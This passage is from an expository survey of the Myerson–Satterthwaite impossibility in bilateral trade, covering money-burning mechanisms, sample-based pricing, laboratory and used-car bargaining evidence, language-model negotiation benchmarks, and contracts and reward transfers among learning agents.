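Hagerty and Rogerson's result requires B to pay exactly what S receives. A scheme could instead charge B more than it pays S and destroy the difference. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, explain that this cannot help if honesty only has to be optimal on average, because the scheme could return the money instead without changing who trades. It also cannot help a dominant-strategy scheme without lotteries. But they prove that in a dominant-strategy scheme with lotteries, destroying money can make both traders better off.

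S's value is *low* if it is at most 0.1 and *middling* if it is between 0.1 and 0.55. B's value is *high* if it is at least 0.9 and *middling* if it is between 0.45 and 0.9. A seller with a low value should trade with a buyer whose value is middling, and a seller with a middling value should trade with a buyer whose value is high. The first deal may need a price of 0.45 or less, and the second a price of 0.55 or more. No single price works for both, so a lottery over prices can complete each deal only half the time.

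Suppose the scheme completes each of these deals with probability x, and a low seller always trades with a high buyer. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, that high buyer must pay 0.45x + 0.9(1 − x), and the low seller must receive 0.55x + 0.1(1 − x). The buyer's payment covers the seller's if x is at most 8/9, so both difficult deals can go through 89% of the time instead of 50%. Without lotteries, x would have to be 1, and the scheme would collect 0.45 but pay out 0.55.

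The scheme destroys 0.35 in each difficult deal, which can be the deal's entire gain. To leave the traders better off, Babaioff and colleagues link many such steps, so that most of the gain comes from deals between agents two steps apart. Their scheme completes these deals more than half the time and leaves the traders over half of the possible gain. A posted price allows at most three of these kinds of deals, however many kinds there are. The advantage of destroying money over posting a price can therefore be arbitrarily large, and each trader benefits.

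This applies only to certain distributions. Babaioff and colleagues also prove that dominant-strategy schemes that destroy money cannot guarantee any fixed share of the first-best gain, even if the destroyed money is counted as part of the gain. To guarantee a fixed share when there are many adjacent small deals, a scheme would have to complete each one often enough, which would require it to complete larger deals with ever higher probability, eventually above 1.

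### Values that come in steps

All these guarantees concern worst cases. Othman and Sandholm, in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (2009), asked how often efficient trade is impossible when each agent has only a few possible values. They generated thousands of distributions and used a linear program to check whether any scheme could be efficient and voluntary without outside money.

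In their simplest example, the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's is 0 or 2. They drew the probabilities at random 30,000 times and found that efficient trade was possible in about 85% of cases. We can check this with the rents. If u is the probability that the buyer's value is 3 and q the probability that the seller's is 0, efficient trade requires

1/u + 1/q ≥ 3.

This holds for about 82% of combinations, which is close to their estimate. It fails when both probabilities are high, which makes trade nearly always worthwhile and gives each agent a strong reason to hide this.

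Efficient trade becomes rarer as the number of possible values grows. With completely random probabilities, it was possible in 26% of cases when each agent had five possible values and in 0.1% when each had ten. For rounded normal distributions with independently chosen means, the figures were 70% and 32%. However, Othman and Sandholm note that many of the successful cases involved few opportunities to trade. For rounded uniform distributions, efficient trade was possible only with fewer than five values.

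They also calculated the smallest average subsidy that would make efficient trade possible, and described it as relatively small. For uniform values, it was 0.017 with five possible values and 0.119 with 20. But the gain from trade is also small, so the subsidy is 21% of the available gain with five values and 84% with 20, and it approaches 100% as the steps become finer. The impossibility is less common with a coarse set of values, but 20 possible values are enough to bring S and B close to the continuous case.

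In some of the successful cases, the scheme had to destroy money. Othman and Sandholm do not let the scheme pay the buyer or charge the seller, which rules out some ways of returning the money. Without that restriction, destroying money never helps when honesty only has to be optimal on average.

### Prices from data

A posted price requires much less information than the second-best scheme, but somebody still has to choose it. One past observation can be enough to guarantee a share of the gain. Suppose S's and B's values come from the same distribution, and the scheme uses one earlier value from that distribution as the price. Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin (2026) report in *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* that this gets half of the first-best gain on average. In the uniform case, the average gain is 1/12, compared with 1/8 when a designer who knows the distribution sets the price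 at 1/2.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues study a broker who wants to earn something from the trade. The broker takes two past values, charges B the higher one and pays S the lower one. This always achieves at least 7/24 of the first-best gain, or about 29%. In the uniform case it achieves 30%, of which the broker keeps a third. If S's and B's distributions differ and B's values tend to be higher, the guarantee is 1/4 without a broker and about 1/8 with one.

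A platform that handles many deals can keep improving its prices. In *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues (2025) study a broker who meets a new seller and buyer in each round and tries to maximize profit. The broker uses dominant-strategy schemes, so the traders have no reason to misreport their values. If each pair of values comes from the same unknown distribution, the broker's total shortfall compared with the best such scheme grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds cuts the average shortfall per round by about half. The result holds even if the seller's and buyer's values are correlated.

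Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that when values can follow any pattern over time, some sequences prevent any learning method from reliably securing more than two thirds of the best scheme's profit.

Their broker maximises profit, which usually means restricting trade. Earlier work on learning for efficiency tried to learn the best posted price, so in the uniform case even a perfect learner would reach only 1/8, not 9/64. The broker's guarantee also depends on the broker meeting new traders each round. If the same S and B came back every round, they could misreport early to get better prices later.

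## What people and language-model agents do when values are hidden

In equilibrium, no procedure gives self-interested agents more than 84% of the available gain when values are uniform between 0 and 1. People who can talk before they bargain have done better than equilibrium play allows. Professional car dealers fall well short of the limit in their own market. Language models seem to close more deals than self-interested agents could, though some accept deals that lose them money.

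### Sealed offers in the laboratory

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments on the sealed-offer game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed. Because the game has many equilibria, theory alone does not predict how well people will do. The subjects captured a large portion of the gains. Their offers roughly fitted the equilibrium in which each offer is a linear function of the agent's value, which is also the most efficient equilibrium when values are uniformly distributed.

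The experiments suggest that ordinary people shade their offers much as the theory predicts. We cannot tell from these experiments whether a different procedure would have done better.

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that people who could communicate before making their offers did better than equilibrium play allows, especially when they met face to face. They often used "dyadic" strategies, in which the two parties settle on a single price that reflects both values. For example, if S's value is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, both might write down 0.5 and trade, whereas they would not trade in the linear equilibrium.

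In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compare face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication before buyers and sellers with independent private values make a single round of simultaneous offers. They report that communication helped people do better than game theory predicts. They attribute this to one party disclosing something about its value and the other reciprocating.

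The share of the gain that people realise depends partly on which values are drawn. The 84% limit is an average over all pairs of uniform values, so a session with many wide gaps between the paired values could exceed it even if everyone played the equilibrium. But a lucky draw is unlikely to explain an improvement that appears only in the groups that could talk.

### How people can beat the limit

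Talking does not raise the limit, because the revelation principle covers every procedure, including an hour of conversation followed by sealed offers. Self-interested agents in equilibrium could still get no more than 84%, so the people in these experiments must have behaved differently from the agents in the theorem.

They may dislike lying. Suppose S and B tell each other their values and trade at the midpoint. If B is honest, a seller with value s could gain at most an extra (1 − s)²/12 on average by exaggerating. This extra gain averages 1/36 across sellers and never exceeds 1/12. B could gain similarly by understating its value. If lying feels at least as bad as losing 1/12, both agents stay honest and realise the whole gain from trade. In an experiment with values of up to $10, the extra gain from lying would average about 28 cents and never exceed 83 cents, so even a mild dislike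 of lying could be enough to keep them honest.

People may also care about the other side. Suppose each agent gives the other's gain a quarter of the weight it gives its own. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, S then asks 2s/3 + 2/9 and B offers 2b/3 + 1/9. They trade whenever B's value exceeds S's by at least 1/6, instead of 1/4, and they get 93% of the available gain. If the weight is a half, they get 97%.

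The proof is still valid in both cases, but one of its premises is false. A seller who dislikes lying, or who cares about the harm a lie does to B, needs a smaller information rent to stay honest. Some people may also be unable to imitate another type convincingly, particularly face to face.

Honest traders do not always make bargaining efficient, however. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) studied a sealed-offer game in which each trader had two possible values, chosen so that a fully efficient equilibrium existed. In theory, that equilibrium disappears if some traders report their true values. When computerised traders did this in the experiment, efficiency did not fall, but it stayed below 100% with or without them. Most human subjects shaded their offers, and efficiency again rose when they could talk face to face.

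### Shading when honesty pays

A mechanism can fail in practice if people misreport when honesty would serve them better. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people kept shading their offers even when honesty was a strictly dominant strategy and shading reduced both their own earnings and the joint gain. The study suggests that people may have a built-in bias towards misrepresentation, and it looks for ways of presenting the problem that lead to better choices.

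This matters for VCG mechanisms, which are efficient only if agents recognise that honesty is best for them. It also makes simple honesty a less convincing explanation for the results on communication. People seem to be more honest in conversation than when they write a number on a form, even when honesty on the form is in their interest.

### Used cars

Laboratory subjects bargain over small sums, whereas Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 bargaining sequences from US wholesale used-car auctions. The buyers are car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large companies. Each car first goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below that price, the highest bidder and the seller can bargain by alternating offers.

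Nobody can observe the traders' values directly, so Larsen estimated them in steps:

1. The auction prices reveal the distribution of buyers' values, after adjusting for differences between the cars.
2. The auction price is also the first offer in the bargaining. A seller who accepts it must value the car at no more than that price, and a seller who walks away must value it at no less. These responses put upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' values.
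3. The records of which negotiations succeeded show how much of the gain the traders realised. Larsen compared this with the first-best and second-best gains.

The table gives the results for cars sold by dealers. Most are ranges because the sellers' values are known only within limits.

| | Average gain per negotiation | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| First best | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Second best | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
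| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

The difference between the first two rows is the loss that private information makes unavoidable. Larsen estimates this loss at $9 to $59 per negotiation, less than 2.5% of the first-best gain, compared with 16% for the slot. Sellers' values were mostly well below buyers' values, so imitation was less of a problem. The second-best scheme would miss some worthwhile deals, but only those that create little gain.

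Actual bargaining fell short of the second best by another $377 to $1,123. The total loss was 17–23% of the first-best gain, and in about half of the failed negotiations, the buyer and seller should have traded. For cars sold by large companies, the total loss was 12–20%.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore explains very little of the loss in this market. The dealers may have been playing an inefficient equilibrium, or alternating offers may be an inefficient procedure. The second-best scheme may also be an unfair comparison, since it requires the designer and the traders to know the distributions of values. Larsen points out that all these problems still stem from private information. Many of them might disappear if both sides knew both values.

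The preliminary auction also helps, because it selects the buyer who values the car most. Larsen estimates that 39–45% of the gain would be lost if the seller bargained with a random bidder instead. Private information alone would account for only a small part of that loss.

Communication seems to help outside the laboratory too. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied bargaining before and after traders gained the ability to send messages. Negotiations typically succeeded 44% of the time, and traders who used messages were eight percentage points more likely to agree than they would have been without them. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because traders needed time to learn to use messages well. Without estimates of the traders' values, we cannot tell from a higher success rate what share of the available gain they realised.

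### Language models with hidden reservation prices

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the theorem's setting with language models. The buyer and seller agents each had a hidden *reservation price*, the most the buyer could pay or the least the seller could accept. They exchanged messages and binding offers for up to ten rounds. Their instructions gave negotiating advice and required them to check whether each deal would lose them money.

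Five models played both roles against each other and against themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the items. The table shows how the models did against all opponents, and its last column covers only the 200 items for which no worthwhile deal existed.

| Model | Worthwhile deals closed as buyer | Worthwhile deals closed as seller | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Losing sales accepted |
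|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 96% | 47% | 77% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97% | 92% | 45% | 73% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 95% | 34% | 58% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 92% | 35% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 95% | 24% | 58% | 1.9% |

Overall, the agents closed about 94% of the worthwhile deals. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a loss less than 1% of the time. When none existed, buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of negotiations, but sellers did so more often. Against o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5%.

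We can compare the 94% with the theoretical limit. Bergemann and colleagues drew the buyer's and seller's reservation prices from uniform distributions based on each item's past prices. For items from Craigslist, an online classified-ads site, they set the low price at half the high price. If the low price is 1, the seller's reservation price is uniform between 0.6 and 0.9, and the buyer's is uniform between 0.4 and 2.1.

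By the same calculation as for the slot, the average gap among completed deals must be at least 0.75, but the average among all worthwhile deals is only about 0.68. The best voluntary scheme therefore rejects deals with a gap below about 0.14. It completes 89% of worthwhile deals and gets 99% of the gain. The limit on completed deals is lower for items with a narrower range of past prices.

The models probably closed more deals than self-interested agents could in equilibrium, at least if those agents knew how the prices were drawn. But the models did not necessarily realise more of the gain. If the missed deals were no smaller than the others, the models got only about 94% of the gain, which is below the 99% limit. Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as context for the deals that even the strongest agents missed, but from the theorem we would expect more missed deals than they found.

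The likely reason is that some models concede more than a self-interested agent should. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave up about two thirds of its remaining possible gain in each round, and it got only 24% of the gain when it reached a deal. Although it conceded quickly, it was also the least successful buyer at closing deals. The most successful seller, o3, opened at about three times its reservation price and then made large concessions.

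Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. They then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which raised the number of deals again but reversed some of the improvement in the models' share. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a losing deal, so this second stage is weak evidence of how a well-designed reward would work.

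### When only the buyer has a secret

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The buyer had private information about demand but the seller had none, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not directly apply.

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the first-best gain before counting the cost of delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. Delay used up 21–34% of the first-best gain, depending on how costly Liang and Xu assume it to be. They treat these costs as a stress test, since AI agents may be able to complete several rounds very quickly.

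In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The strongest group also realised 98.9% of the gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest, although it took more rounds.

A better model did not always get better terms. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The patience that the instructions assigned to each agent mattered even more. Liang and Xu could attribute some of the variation in how agents divided the gain to their experimental design, and assigned patience explained 90% of that portion. An owner can therefore change its agent's bargaining position by telling it to be more patient, regardless of how much delay actually harms the owner.

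Agents do not always make good use of information that the other side reveals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examined negotiations between language models in consumer markets and found that buyers often kept demanding a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. This persistence caused most deadlocks and lost the buyers deals, though they may have been right to doubt the seller, since a stated minimum can be a bluff.

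The same study found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget. Discounts varied by nearly 9% between the lowest and highest budgets. A buyer's agent that knows its owner's bank balance may therefore overpay even if it never tells the seller the balance.

### Bidding in a Vickrey auction

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether language models report their values honestly when a VCG mechanism, also called the *pivotal mechanism*, makes honesty their best policy. They gave three agents values of 40, 65 and 90 for one item. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, which is the simplest case of the mechanism.

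The auction ran 30 times with each of two Meta models, and the item went to the right agent every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was 90.

The inaccurate bids did no harm because the second-highest value was only 65. If it had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost to an honest rival, and the item would have gone to the wrong agent. The perfect efficiency score therefore reflects both the large gap between the values and the models' behaviour. The experiment also used only one set of values, so it cannot show whether Llama 4 Scout would be as honest in a closer contest.

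Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good twice as highly as the other, so the best division gave each agent all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods equally achieved 75% of the highest total value. When the agents agreed, they averaged between 75% and 84% of that maximum, so they often gave up much of the benefit of specialising. This task does not test the theorem, because the theorem requires uncertainty about whether to trade, and here a worthwhile deal always existed.

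The evidence is also weak. This preprint covers two models from one developer. An error in detecting agreements initially made one success rate look much lower than it was, but the researchers corrected it. They also disclosed that a third task, with three agents, had succeeded only once in 24 attempts.

Other evidence suggests that language models may follow honest strategies more reliably than people do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested mechanisms that match participants according to their stated preferences. Those that made honesty a dominant strategy worked even better with language models than with humans. The models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither. The models may have recognised a textbook example, so they could do worse under an unfamiliar rule with the same incentives.

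### Which results may soon be out of date

The rates at which agents sign losing deals will probably become outdated first. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the rate fell from 19.2% for the weakest model to zero for the strongest, and a simple program could check each contract for a loss before the agent signs. All the models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament were released in 2025 or earlier, so their exact success rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The inaccurate bids of Llama 3.1 8B are even weaker evidence because the model is small and old.

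Better models may stop closing more deals than the theory allows. An agent trained only to earn more for its owner should learn to exploit opponents that concede too quickly, and those opponents should learn to hold out. Both would then behave more like the self-interested agents in the theorem and should start to miss deals where the gap between the two sides' values is small. Imitation training had this effect in Bergemann and colleagues' study, where the trained models took a larger share but closed fewer deals.

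The results for o3 point the other way, because it took the largest share and still closed the most deals in both roles. But four of its five opponents were weaker bargainers, and some conceded so easily that they sold at a loss. The theorem applies when each agent plays its best reply to the other, which rarely happens in a tournament of unequal models.

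## Contracts and reward transfers among learning agents

Agents that bargain can also sign binding contracts, promise payments in advance or pass rewards to one another while they learn. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, and some reach the highest total value with payments that sum to zero. Each of these must give up one of the four requirements or rely on a setting where a premise of the theorems does not hold. Payments can fail even when every agent knows what each outcome is worth to everyone.

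### Hidden effort in a team

Suppose two agents work on a project and nobody can see how hard either of them works. If their efforts are a₁ and a₂, the project earns a₁ + a₂, and effort a costs an agent a²/2. The total gain, which is earnings minus the cost of effort, is highest when each agent chooses an effort of 1. The project then earns 2 at a total cost of 1. If the agents split the earnings equally, each keeps only half of what an extra unit of effort earns, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. The total gain falls from 1 to 0.75. With ten agents and equal shares, the team gets 19% of the possible gain.

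Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no other way of sharing the earnings solves the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof, which works like this in the example:

1. Suppose some sharing rule makes an effort of 1 optimal for both agents. An agent that cuts its effort to 0.9 saves 0.095, and the project earns 1.9 instead of 2. The agent's pay must therefore fall by at least 0.095 when the project earns 1.9.
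2. Nobody can tell which agent worked less, so the other agent's pay must also fall by at least 0.095.
3. Total pay must then fall by at least 0.19. But the project earns only 0.1 less, and the agents share everything it earns, so total pay falls by only 0.1.

The difficulty resembles the deficit of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism in trade. Each agent must receive the full effect of its own choice on the two agents' total reward, and that total is too small to cover both payments.

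The team can solve the problem by threatening to destroy money. It could pay each agent 1 if the project earns at least 2, and otherwise destroy the earnings. If one agent chooses an effort of 1, the other does best to match it, and the team never has to carry out the threat. However, doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because an agent working alone would spend 2 to earn 1. The threat is also hard to believe, since both agents would rather share 1.9 than destroy it. Holmström concluded that an outside principal is useful for running schemes whose payments do not add up to the earnings. He suggested that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

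Whether these solutions work depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that when agents are risk-averse, a contract that does not balance the budget may fail to produce the best effort. A balanced "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when the project does badly, can then work in more cases than any other balanced contract.

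### Promises that backfire

Agents that can see each other's actions can promise to pay for good ones. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published 2005) showed that the outcome can be inefficient even if these promises are binding and cost nothing to make.

In the main example, two agents decide whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent, and the second another 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 4. Without payments, neither contributes.

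If each agent promises to pay the other agent 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both can contribute. But each agent can do better with a different promise. Suppose the first agent instead promises to pay the second 1.1 for each contribution either of them makes. Contributing now costs the first agent an extra 1.1, so it will not contribute, and the second agent knows this. The second agent still contributes, because the payment of 1.1 slightly exceeds its loss of 1. The first agent gains 2.9 instead of 2, the second gains only 0.1, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

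Jackson and Wilkie trace the problem to what each agent could get if it alone can make promises. An agent in this example could get almost 3 by paying the other just over 1 to contribute. With two agents, an outcome can survive only if it gives each agent at least this much. The two amounts total almost 6, but the best outcome is worth only 4, so no efficient outcome survives. Earlier researchers had found that mutual promises could lead to efficient outcomes, but they allowed only certain kinds of promise, such as matching part of the other agent's contribution.

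A promise of payment can make the outcome worse even if the payment is never made. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers on a collision course. The best outcome is for the first driver to swerve, which gives it 1 and the second driver 2. But the first driver can promise the second a payment of 20 if the first driver swerves. The first driver then certainly won't swerve, so the second must. No payment is made, and the first driver gets 2 while the second gets nothing.

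Their remedy is to have the agents make promises over several rounds, with a small cap on each round, and continue only if all of them agree. In one of their examples, two agents each choose A or B. They get nothing if both choose A, and each loses 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3. The first agent can promise to pay the second 1 for this outcome in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and end up with 4 and 3. If either agent departs from the plan, they stop making promises and both choose A. This threat remains credible because one round of promises is too small to make either agent gain by switching to B while the other chooses A.

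Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, agents can improve on any equilibrium of the original game in this way and reach the highest total value. The agents may still fail to find the efficient plan, since less efficient equilibria can also exist. The proof assumes that each agent knows the others' payoffs, because agents need this information to choose the right promises and threats.

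### Earlier schemes for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When several agents learn together, each may increase its own reward at the others' expense. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed letting agents bind themselves, before they enter a shared environment, to transfers of reward that sum to zero. The researchers proved that this leads to the highest total reward if the agents can observe everything relevant about the environment. Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource.

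The computing slot example shows why full observation matters. S proposes a contract that B can accept or refuse. If S knows b, it can ask for slightly less than b, such as just under 0.6 when b is 0.6, and every worthwhile deal goes through. If S knows only the distribution of b, it makes the same offer as in the random-offerer mechanism, and the average gain falls from 1/6 to 1/8. Because the transfers still sum to zero and B can still refuse, the scheme loses efficiency once b is private.

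Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup studied a less formal scheme called *gifting*, in which agents can give each other rewards. In some variants the gift is deducted from the giver's own reward, and in others it is not. Only gifts that aren't deducted could supply the minimum subsidy for efficient trade, because they are outside money.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) considers agents that learn on behalf of different users, who decide whether to let their agents pay one another. Payments often benefit even selfish users. In one type of game, the equilibrium without payments may achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest total welfare. With payments, users in symmetric positions always achieve at least half of it. If their positions differ, only the better of the two equilibria has such a guarantee. Payments help a great deal in these games, but users still don't always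 reach the best outcome.

### Votes and contracts with known values

Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, lets agents promise each other payments before a vote. The payments depend on which alternative wins and always sum to zero. Under the consensus rule, an alternative wins only if every agent ranks it first, and otherwise a default wins. In Kavner's example, five agents choose between a default and a new plan:

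| Agent | Default | New plan | New plan after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 17 |

Agent 5 pays 4 in total to the three agents who would otherwise lose, and everyone can then vote for the new plan. Kavner proves that under the consensus rule a stable arrangement of this kind always exists, meaning that no group of agents can gain by changing its votes and promises together. The stable outcome has the highest total value because otherwise the whole group could agree on something better. Jackson and Wilkie's agents, by contrast, act alone, and each can gain at the other's expense.

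Green and Laffont's impossibility result concerns agents with private values, and Kavner's model has none. Kavner is therefore too generous in describing the model's result as restoring efficiency and budget balance where the classical impossibility results generally apply. If agent 1 alone knew its loss from the new plan, it could claim to lose 6 instead of 2. Agent 5 gains 8 and owes 2 to agents 3 and 4, so it would have exactly 6 left to pay agent 1. Every agent with a veto would be tempted to exaggerate in the same way, like the owners of the 100 adjoining plots.

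In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested whether language models can negotiate and use contracts. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game on a board of 16 squares. Two agents must cross the board, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it fails to reach the goal.

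On 40 of the 80 boards, the red agent can reach the goal alone but the blue agent needs help. Suppose blue needs a single red chip. Red loses 5 points by giving it away, and blue can then score 75 instead of zero. In one version of the game, the agents can agree that blue will transfer up to 20 points to red if blue reaches the goal. Any transfer above 5 points leaves both better off. In two other versions, the contract covers chips for particular squares. Software carries out one of these contracts automatically, while a separate language model interprets the other from the agents' conversation.

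Wyse and colleagues ran the game with six models, each playing against a copy of itself. They report that the agents did poorly on the unequal boards, and that contracts could lead to better cooperation than ordinary trading. The contracts address the problem that an agent can accept help now and refuse to return it later. The game doesn't involve private values of the kind in the theorem, since both agents are scored by the same rule. On the unequal boards, there is also always a worthwhile deal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may negotiate better, but better negotiation on these boards wouldn't show how contracts perform when values are private.

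### A share of the reward in return for information

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), one agent has private information but cannot act, and the other must act on what the first chooses to reveal. The informed agent can offer a contract that promises a certain degree of honesty in return for a share *c* of the other agent's reward.

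Their simplest example is a professor who writes recommendation letters to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires a student. The recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. Without payments, the professor does best to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which makes the letters just reliable enough for the recruiter to follow them. The professor then gains 2/3 on average and the recruiter gains nothing. Learning agents came fairly close to this, with average rewards of 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter.

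A contract cannot raise the total here, because hiring a weak student gives the professor exactly what it costs the recruiter. Suppose instead that hiring a weak student costs the recruiter 2. Without a contract, the professor recommends a quarter of the weak students, and the total gain is 1/2. If a contract gives the professor a share *c* of the recruiter's gains and losses, recommending a weak student brings the professor 1 but costs it 2*c*. The professor is then honest if *c* is above 1/2, which raises the total to 2/3. If *c* is 0.9, the professor gets 0.63 and the recruiter only 0.03. Sreenivas and Larson likewise found that the informed agent could take much of the other's gain, and charged more when the other agent could observe little for itself.

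The scheme is efficient despite private information because the professor commits to a policy before meeting the student. This resembles a contract that S and B sign before they know their values. A professor who had already met a weak student would want to break the commitment. The contract also requires both sides to see the recruiter's reward, because a recruiter who could understate it would pay less.

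### Learning what to pay

A principal who doesn't know what an agent wants could try to find out by offering different payments. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a principal and an agent who both learn over many episodes. The agent's actions affect both parties' rewards and what happens next, and the principal can pay the agent for particular actions. The principal first estimates which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to guide the agent towards the highest total reward. If the agent's learning and exploration meet certain conditions, the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss approaches zero.

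Suppose the agent values one action 0.3 more than a second, and the principal values the second 0.7 more than the first. The principal can raise its offer for the second action until the agent switches, at just over 0.3. Both are then better off, and the payments balance because the agent receives whatever the principal pays.

But a patient agent could refuse every offer below 0.6. It would lose a little during the first phase and earn almost twice as much per round afterwards. Helou's conditions avoid this problem by restricting how the agent responds, so the scheme doesn't have to make honesty the agent's best policy. Helou cites earlier work showing that without some such restriction, the principal's loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Assuming that the agent won't mislead the principal is reasonable for a simple learning program that takes the best current offer, but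 harder to defend for an agent whose owner wants it to bargain well.

### Private values and a balanced budget

*BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, 2026) keeps the assumption that values are private. Several principals want a team of agents to succeed at a project, and each principal alone knows what success is worth to it. Everyone knows what effort would cost each agent, but the principals can't observe the effort, so they pay only if the project succeeds. A broker collects the principals' payments and pays the agents. Honest bidding must be a dominant strategy for the principals, and none of them may lose by taking part.

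Shi and colleagues measure a scheme by the total value of the principals who are allowed to benefit, multiplied by the project's chance of success, without subtracting the agents' costs. If outsiders can cover a deficit, a scheme can guarantee at least a fixed share of what the best contract could achieve by spending the principals' total value on the agents. If the budget must balance, no deterministic scheme can guarantee any positive share of this benchmark, even with only two agents.

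An example with a single principal shows the difficulty. A weak agent gives the project a 1% chance of success and will work for a payment of 1 on success. A strong agent gives it a 50% chance and will work for 10.

1. A principal with value 1 can only just afford the weak agent. To achieve anything for this principal, the scheme must provide the weak agent at a price of exactly 1.
2. A principal with value 10.1 can afford the strong agent. At a price of 10, it would gain 0.1 half the time, or 0.05 on average.
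3. By bidding 1, the same principal would get the weak agent and gain 9.1 with a probability of 1%, or 0.091 on average. It therefore understates its value, and the project has a 1% chance of success instead of 50%.

The broker could keep this principal honest by charging about 9.9 for the strong agent, but would then need outside money to pay the agent 10. If the weak agent were even weaker, the same would happen to principals with values closer to 10, and their loss would be greater, so no positive share is possible in the worst case.

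Randomization helps, but the share that a scheme can guarantee must still fall at least in proportion to the number of agents. Shi and colleagues get a better result by comparing their scheme with a smaller budget, defined as a quarter of the highest revenue from a single price that at least two principals would pay. If the principals' values are 10, 6, 5 and 1, the best such price is 5, which three of them would pay, for a revenue of 15. The benchmark budget is therefore 3.75, although the values total 22. Their scheme divides the principals into two groups at random and uses the bids in one group to set a total charge for the other. It balances the budget, and its guaranteed share of the benchmark falls only with the logarithm of the number of principals.

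Even this partial success depends on knowing the agents' costs. If the agents could also misstate them, the scheme would have to leave rents to the agents as well as the principals.

### Difference rewards

Developers who train a team of agents often want to reward each one for its own contribution. The *difference reward* for agent i is

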